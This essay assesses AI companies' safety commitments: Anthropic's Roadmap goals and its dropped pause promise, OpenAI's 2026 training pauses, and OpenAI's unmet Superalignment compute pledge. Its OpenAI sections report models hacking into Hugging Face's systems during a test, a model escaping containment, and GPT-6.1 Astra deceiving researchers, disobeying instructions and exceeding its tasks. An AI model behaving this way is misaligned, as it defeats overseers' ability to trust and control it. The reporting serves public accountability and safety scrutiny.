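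The dropped check was designed to find serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about problems Claude would overlook. Still, dropping a check that finds nothing can be a sensible way to save effort. Anthropic stated high confidence in the parts of the alignment tests that didn't involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did, but it delivered the interpretability work and fell short on the rest.

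Anthropic had already changed this goal once, in July. The original goal was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Now the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but it also gives the company more time, because it has to train the model first.

### The score under two rules

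In this table, Anthropic passes under the strict rule only if its own records show that it delivered what it first described by the date it first gave. The lenient rule uses Anthropic's own verdict.

| Goal | Original date | When Anthropic reported the outcome | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin security research projects | April 1 | April 2 | Missed by a day | Achieved |
| Report on data retention | April 1 | April 2, for a report finished on March 29 | Achieved | Achieved |
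| First phase of the secure research environment | May 15 | October 19, after moving the date to September 30 | Missed | Achieved |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | September 30 | October 19, for work completed on September 30 | Achieved | Achieved |
| Policy proposals | July 1 | July 8 | Missed by a week | Achieved |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | October 19, for work completed on October 6 | Achieved | Achieved |
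| Claude's Constitution | October 1 | October 19 | Missed | Retired, partly achieved |

The strict score is three out of seven and the lenient score is six. Anthropic met two of the three disputed goals a day late and a week late, which most people would probably forgive. Allowing a week's grace raises the strict score to five. The only serious disagreement is over the secure research environment, which Anthropic counts as done even though it finished the work four and a half months after the original date.

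The archive puts the three pieces of security research under one heading. Counting by its five headings would change the scores slightly, to two out of five and four out of five.

Under the strict rule, a goal must be met as worded and on time, but outsiders need not be able to check the evidence. The retention report and the red-teaming comparison count as achieved even though nobody outside Anthropic can read the report or rerun the comparison, while the policy proposals, which anyone can read, count as missed. If the rule instead required results that an outsider could confirm, the policy goal would do best and most of the others would be uncertain.

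### The five open goals

None of the remaining goals was due by December 5, 2026.

| Date | Goal | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies | Whether it appears and covers funding, access and independence |
| January 1, 2027 | Investigate attacks on Anthropic's products with little or no human help | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
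| January 1, 2027 | Move toward an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development and AI that searches them for threats | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
| January 15, 2027 | Publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | Whether either one appears |
| July 1, 2027 | Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | Anthropic's tally against the list |

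The two policy goals are the easiest to check and perhaps the easiest to achieve. Anthropic can meet the January goal by explaining why it has no proposal. Its chief executive has also already addressed much of what the goals cover. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that included both embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

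The goals dated January 1 matter more, partly because of a forecast in Anthropic's Roadmap. Anthropic thought AI might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. That point may have come early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

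On that day, Anthropic could count three of its six goals as done: its security projects, red-teaming and policy proposals. It had partly achieved the alignment measures, while attack investigations and the monitoring goal, "eyes on everything", were still open. That is hardly "most", although Anthropic could still finish the two open goals before the models it has in mind exist. The monitoring goal is especially relevant because it aims, among other things, to catch AI systems that behave badly while helping to build their successors. As one measure, outsiders can track the figures Anthropic published in September on how well people oversee its AI agents.

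### What the public record leaves out

The log is better than most company records of this kind. Because Anthropic keeps the old wording, anyone can see that the clarification to the Constitution goal moved the starting point of the 90 days. The company also logs corrections of typing errors, such as a deadline for the security research that it displayed from May to July as September 15 instead of September 30.

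However, Anthropic redacts the public version of the Roadmap. It says it does this to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, and that it gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both reasons are plausible for a document about security. But under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists in its Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models, and aims to justify it briefly. The policy has no such rule for the Roadmap, so outsiders can't be sure they are seeing all the goals.

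Employees provide some check on this. They can compare the public grades with the full goals and report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But they would find it harder to explain such a concern if the relevant goal was confidential.

Even an honest company can grade itself wrongly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. The report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the company's models. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, but concluded that other problems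 of this kind were now more likely to exist. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the record, but for months the public had only a rating made without knowledge of the problem.

Outside organizations sometimes review Risk Reports. METR reviewed part of the February report and published one review of the text it originally received and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The Roadmap has no comparable review. Anthropic plans to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review will not focus on results. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic maintains a Roadmap without assessing whether the red-teaming system works well.

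This could improve soon in two ways. First, Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, and the policy calls for a new one every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027 and should explain what happened to the Constitution goal. Second, the plans for the automated research threshold include reporting on the status of several Roadmap goals, subject to review by at least one independent expert party.

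### Whether Anthropic chose easy goals

A company that grades itself can get good marks by setting easy goals, and some of Anthropic's were easy. Two of the eight original goals, to begin some projects and to write a report, were due about five weeks after the launch, and Anthropic was highly confident of meeting both. These are reasonable first steps, but they shouldn't count as much as the red-teaming system, which might have failed.

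In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that "even the ambitious goals don't seem ambitious". His more basic objection was that Anthropic's plans for automated research deal with theft, misuse and existing bad behavior, but not with the main danger, AI that rapidly improves itself and outsmarts the people in charge. If he is right, Anthropic could achieve everything on the list and still be unprepared. The new goal on the pace of development at least addresses the subject, though only through a policy document.

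The Roadmap has also had no dated alignment goal since October 19, only a plan to keep the public Constitution in step with the version used in training. Anthropic says it will publish more of its thinking but hasn't said when. The hardest remaining goals are probably the central monitoring of AI development and the long list of security improvements. Completing a "strong majority" of that list is enough to meet the security goal, so Anthropic could succeed while leaving out the most difficult items.

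One remedy would be for Anthropic to publish the resources it will commit to a goal as well as the result it hopes for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, suggested that the company commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. This would cost money, and an auditor could check whether Anthropic had kept the commitment even if the research failed. Williams and Freund also pointed out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Still, they thought the Roadmap was valuable because concrete near-term goals make it easier to see whether the company's larger plans are realistic.

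### No clear equivalent elsewhere

Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with safety frameworks and hoped in March that some would adopt roadmaps too. There is a precedent, since by Anthropic's account OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. But nine months after the Roadmap's launch, no other frontier developer appears to publish dated safety goals with a public log of changes and results.

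Without a second roadmap for comparison, it is hard to say whether three or six out of seven is a good score. Anthropic's missed dates are public only because it published the dates, so counting missed goals would make OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI look better simply because they have disclosed less.

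## Promises to pause development and their revision

The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap partly replaced a conditional promise to pause, which was a stronger kind of statement. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build them faster than it could put its safety procedures into practice. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, and had never announced a pause under it.

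### The first version and its narrow exception

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its 2023 models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to breach. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

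Anthropic planned to test a model during training each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger, so a model that narrowly passed one round would still be below that level at the next. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

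Anthropic allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency. In a footnote about how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

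Version 2, from October 2024, brought a much wider exception, which no longer required a rogue state, an imminent catastrophe or consultation with governments. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

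The new exception was in footnote 17, where few readers would have noticed it. On the first page of version 2, Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3 kept

In version 3, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares this with version 2.2.

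| If AI can … | Version 2.2 required | Anthropic's own plan in version 3 | Version 3's recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Level 3 protections | Level 3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make far deadlier weapons | Probably level 4 protections, still undefined | Level 3 protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers on specific threats | Protections that even well-funded teams are unlikely to beat |
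| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | At least level 4 security, against theft by states, and probably a case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | The Roadmap's projects and a Risk Report with outside review | A strong argument that neither states nor insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models won't cause one themselves |

Anthropic kept its existing protections and turned most of the harder future ones into recommendations. It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, the company has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has to catch up with their standards.

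Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and either careless or just secretive. Anthropic has therefore kept its commitment mainly for cases where pausing would set it back least. It has also shifted the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3, Anthropic is no longer bound by its promise to delay if it is unsure what its rivals are doing.

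Anthropic stated in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Whether it now has to delay anything depends largely on what it believes about OpenAI, Google and other competitors, and outsiders can't see that.

If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing development partly by pointing to its rivals, it must explain this in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Since April, Anthropic has also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which commits it to very little.

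### Anthropic's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, and Anthropic itself gave overlapping reasons for the change. Their argument has five premises.

1. The total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.
2. No company can meet the highest safeguards by itself. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in time, except by stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.
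3. The evidence of danger is unclear. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low. But longer laboratory studies haven't shown that it is high, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.
4. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, a company will be tempted not to declare it. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.
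5. Governments have not made everyone slow down, and probably won't soon.

If all this is true, Anthropic would eventually have either paused to little benefit or abandoned the promise at the last minute. On this view, it was better to replace the promise early with goals it could reach.

The fourth premise has some support from Anthropic's record. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment required more subjective judgment than it would like. In November, when much less depended on the answer, it declared that it had met a higher threshold. Karnofsky's argument predicts this pattern, although Anthropic made the November statement in a prospectus, where leaving out something important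 can be legally risky.

The first premise is less convincing when Anthropic is ahead, and Anthropic conceded this in version 3 by keeping a promise for that case. On the third premise, Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that might have pushed others to act. Nobody has tested this. Karnofsky thought pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he didn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

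Williams and Freund also used the fifth premise against Anthropic, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have pushed for it harder than it had by March.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the old promise may have been a mistake but still concluded that Anthropic had broken it. He praised the company for saying so in advance, and said almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once promised to, if pausing made no sense. He objected that people had relied on the promise when deciding how much to trust and support the company, and that breaking it would make later cooperation between companies harder.

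Anthropic advertised the promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy and said the company was acting "unilaterally". Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic online that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast.

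In Anthropic's defense, the company could change every version of the policy with its board's approval, and by Habryka's own account Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3, said the early versions were full of ambiguities and thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context. But he conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and said the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

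Thomas remembered that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened with the "public commitment". So for about a year, the public was reading a promise that people at the company were already working to replace.

It is easier to prove that Anthropic oversold its promise to pause than that it broke it. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and there is no public evidence that it trained or released a model when the old rules required a pause. But it gained trust and recruits from a promise that its own board could rewrite. Habryka seems right that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was correct to drop it, and that the company should still face consequences for having made the promise.

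Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They preferred the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. However, they worried that other companies would copy the retreat without copying the new reports.

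### Telling an honest revision from a moved goalpost

A company may have good reasons to change a rule, so the change alone is little evidence of bad faith. An honest revision usually comes before the old rule becomes a burden. The company says plainly what it has weakened and gives a reason that would still make sense if the rule were easy to keep. A company that changes a rule to excuse its own failure tends to wait until it has missed the target or is about to, and then calls the change a clarification.

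Anthropic has revised its policy often enough to test this on.

| Revision | Circumstances | Anthropic's reason | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | It had recently finished a round of tests three days late | Rushed tests are worse tests | Came after a miss, but Anthropic disclosed the miss |
| May 2025: level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | It put level 3 protections into effect the same month | The main dangers don't depend on such people stealing a model | Closest to moving the goalposts |
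| February 2026: no general promise to pause | No known breach, but one threshold was getting hard to rule out | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Early and well argued, but not plain about what was lost |
| July 2026: AI research counts as automated only if overall progress speeds up, or if AI could affordably replace all the company's researchers | Four months before it declared the threshold met | The threshold should capture runaway self-improvement | Narrower in one respect, but Anthropic soon declared it met anyway |

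The May 2025 change may have been right, because someone who wants help with a weapon can more easily trick a public chatbot than recruit a trusted engineer. Before the change, Anthropic's standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but it narrowed the standard just as the company had to start meeting it.

In February, Anthropic explained at length why it had revised its policy, and it keeps the old versions online for comparison. But its announcement did not mention the promise to pause. Readers had to compare the two policies, or read Karnofsky, to learn that this promise, the best-known part of the old policy, had been removed.

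### Similar clauses at other companies

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and still protect its models better than the competitor did.

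Google DeepMind kept more freedom. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, left the company freedom less directly. It defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an ability that people can already get elsewhere may not count.

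OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check, because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind could cite its clause at almost any time, since some developer will nearly always have weaker protections. Anthropic's version 3 is closer to Google DeepMind's approach, but describes in more detail when Anthropic would still hold back.

Company leaders made similar offers in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if all its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing at least as well. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined laws that would limit the speed of development for everyone. Such offers require little of the speaker at first, because the speaker has to act only if others move first. They could require more later, if a government drafts the law and the company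 has to decide whether to support it.

### Restraint at OpenAI

The clearest cases of a company slowing down in 2026 came from OpenAI. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have hacking abilities that meet its framework's definition of "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, cites both as signs of growing risk.

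According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks for the latest models it meant to release, while it tightened security. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also covered the pause, and Heath (2026) reported in Time's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources to safety.

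The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The timing was awkward because investors were reportedly disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion.

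Some people online asked what evidence outsiders would see that the new safeguards worked, and suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule that out. The reaction also slightly supports Karnofsky's third premise, since even a pause that followed a real break-in didn't convince everyone that the danger was the reason.

OpenAI paused training again in September, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

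OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it had reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

The cost of shelving it is hard to estimate. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. But OpenAI gave up at least several weeks of sales of a supposedly better product when its investors wanted faster growth.

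### Whether the frameworks caused the restraint

The August pause is the best evidence that a framework influenced a company's decisions. OpenAI had already published the Critical threshold and cited it when explaining the slowdown. In the 2025 version of its framework, it had also said it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI said only that Astra might meet the threshold, and its models had just broken into someone else's systems, which was reason enough to stop and fix its security. The framework probably made the pause easier to justify internally and may have made it longer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company would have paused without it.

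There is less reason to credit the framework for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported problems were deception and disobedience, whereas the framework's main thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Even without a safety policy, OpenAI could see that customers might not want an agent that ignores instructions. It may well have applied an internal standard written for this purpose, but outsiders could not have read "the bar" in advance and checked the decision against it.

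Anthropic made the firmest promise to pause development but never announced a pause under it. In April, after dropping the promise, it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release. So companies sometimes show restraint without having committed to it, and a commitment may never lead to a pause.

There is better evidence that a framework can make a company take precautions it would otherwise put off. Anthropic's policy required it to assume the worst when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold for level 3 protections, so it adopted them in May 2025 without being able to show that any model had. It expected the security standard alone to occupy about 5–10% of its employees. Without the requirement to assume the worst, Anthropic could have waited for proof of danger, which it still didn't have nine months later.

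## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a new team for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to apply "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power, to the problem over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to that much. But the four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it is keeping its promise.

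### The Superalignment team

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once models became much smarter than their judges. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behavior and for problems in a model's inner workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

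Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and would count them as solved only if they could convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. This was a public goal, since OpenAI said it might not succeed. The compute was a commitment, and probably more important, because a research team can't run experiments on large models without graphics processing units (GPUs), which product teams also want. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

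Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was breaking up the team and moving them to other work. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, gives the most detailed account of the compute. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team received far less than the promised share through OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Five of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive,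 Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start.

All six sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources may have had grievances, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike had said much the same under his own name. The team very likely got less computing power than most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected.

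More safety researchers left over the summer. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) could name eight others, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

### How the promise changed

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon replied for the company on July 31 that it would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman repeated the promise online the next day, though the wording was different each time. His post appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

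| Statement | Share | Of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety across the company | Not stated |

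Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover more than one team. This is consistent with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI pledged the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and described its work on making ChatGPT and other current products safer as separate. Counting that work too would make the pledge much easier to keep.

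Neither man said how much compute OpenAI had used for safety, although the senators had asked for a percentage if the company wasn't honoring the pledge.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", which most naturally means a fixed amount, measured in July 2023. Many people instead took the pledge to cover a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post ran a headline to that effect in 2023, and the senators wrote of "20 percent of its computing resources".

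The difference grows quickly. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its supply doubles every July.

| July | Total supply | 20% of the 2023 stock | Share of total | 20% of current supply | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 | 20% |
| 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 | 20% |
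| 2027 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% | 320 | 20% |

If OpenAI's compute doubled each year, the fixed amount would be 1.25% of it after four years, a sixteenth of a true 20% share. If the compute tripled each year, the fixed amount would be about 0.25%.

The fixed amount is unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. In the example, OpenAI uses 1,500 units over the four years (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). Setting aside 20 units a year would give alignment research 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. Setting aside 5 units a year would give it 20 units, or 1.3%.

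The source also mentioned a third possibility, in which OpenAI would provide a percent or two in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. That might mean 1 unit a year for three years and then 17, which by then would be only about 2% of the annual supply. So the longer OpenAI waited, the smaller the share of its supply it would give up, and nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken its promise. The researchers would have had hardly any compute for three years.

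An outsider who wanted to check the pledge would need to know OpenAI's total computing power in 2023, which the company didn't give, and how much it has since used for a category of work that it has described in two different ways. OpenAI probably broke the pledge as its own alignment researchers understood it, but it has seven months left to fulfill the pledge as literally worded.

### A version that outsiders could check

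A better pledge would settle four things:

1. **The denominator.** This could be all the GPU-hours the company uses in a year, or only those it uses for research. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.
2. **The period.** A minimum for each year would prevent the company from leaving everything to the end.
3. **What counts as safety work.** The company would publish its definition in advance, with rulings on the doubtful cases.
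4. **Who reports.** A named executive would publish the share every year, and an auditor would check it against the company's records.

For example, a company could promise to devote at least 20% of its research GPU-hours in each calendar year through 2030 to projects that meet a published definition. It would not have to tell competitors how many GPU-hours that is.

Defining which computing counts as alignment research would be the hardest part, as two examples from OpenAI in 2026 show. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in covers its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute that work uses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, though the two are easy to confuse. Monitoring is safety work, but it is not research on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI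 also used most of the compute for its Astra experiments between July 20 and August 6 to test safety and security improvements. Whether those runs count as safety research or as part of building Astra depends on how strict the definition is.

OpenAI seems to have the necessary records. *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, includes figures on how the company divided its GPUs for reinforcement learning among models. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total shrank by only about 2%. OpenAI could presumably also report how much compute goes to alignment research, once it had decided what to include.

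The same figures are a reason for caution about pledges to restrict compute. When OpenAI limited one use of its GPUs, its researchers soon found other uses for them. A company could set aside GPUs for safety but let other teams borrow them when idle, so an auditor would have to check how the GPUs were used as well as which team they were assigned to.

One could also reasonably object to any fixed share, because some alignment research needs good ideas more than chips, and a team with a quota to fill may run wasteful experiments. A company could instead promise to approve every compute request from its alignment researchers up to a limit of 20%, and publish how many it turned down. That would have directly addressed the refusals Kahn's sources described. No frontier developer appears to have a checkable minimum for safety spending, and Anthropic's policy does not include one.

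### Estimating the effort from outside

Without such a report, outsiders have to infer a company's effort mostly from its papers, staff, job advertisements and estimates of its total compute.

Papers are the easiest to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, kept the 80 that dealt with preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also asked which approaches the companies had a commercial reason to pursue anyway. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of more: deliberately building misaligned models to study them, the safety of interacting AI systems, and designing AI to be safe from the start.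 The count is now more than two years old, and research on at least the first has since become more common.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked at a broader range of research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They classed 1,178, about 12%, as being about safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers found large gaps in research on subjects like healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

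The 12% is a share of papers, including those from universities, so it doesn't measure how much of their effort companies devote to safety. A paper that took one person a month counts as much as one that took thousands of GPUs. The two studies also define safety differently. Work on making a chatbot's answers more accurate may count as reliability in the broader study, while the IAPS researchers were looking for work on large-scale harm. Companies can also choose what counts as safety when they label their own work, and some of that work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

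Unpublished work, by contrast, can make the estimates too low. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. For instance, details of how they stop misuse would help attackers. They may also keep research private to protect a product or avoid embarrassment. So a company that publishes little may be doing a lot, and a change in publication policy can look like a change in effort.

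Counting staff avoids some of these problems. Researchers can estimate how many people work on safety from author lists, professional profiles and public resignations. But people notice resignations more than new hires, and job titles can mislead. When OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, a count by team name would have fallen from about 25 to zero, even if some members kept doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

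Job advertisements show what a company wants to do next, though the company may fill an advertised position several times or not at all. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was partly a job advertisement. It ended with an invitation to apply, and the compute pledge presumably helped attract applicants.

Outsiders can also estimate a company's total compute from its chip purchases, spending and data centers' electricity use. This would help establish the total behind a pledge like OpenAI's, which is a share of the company's compute. It reveals almost nothing about how much compute goes to alignment research, because a GPU draws power in the same way whether it is running an alignment experiment or training the next product.

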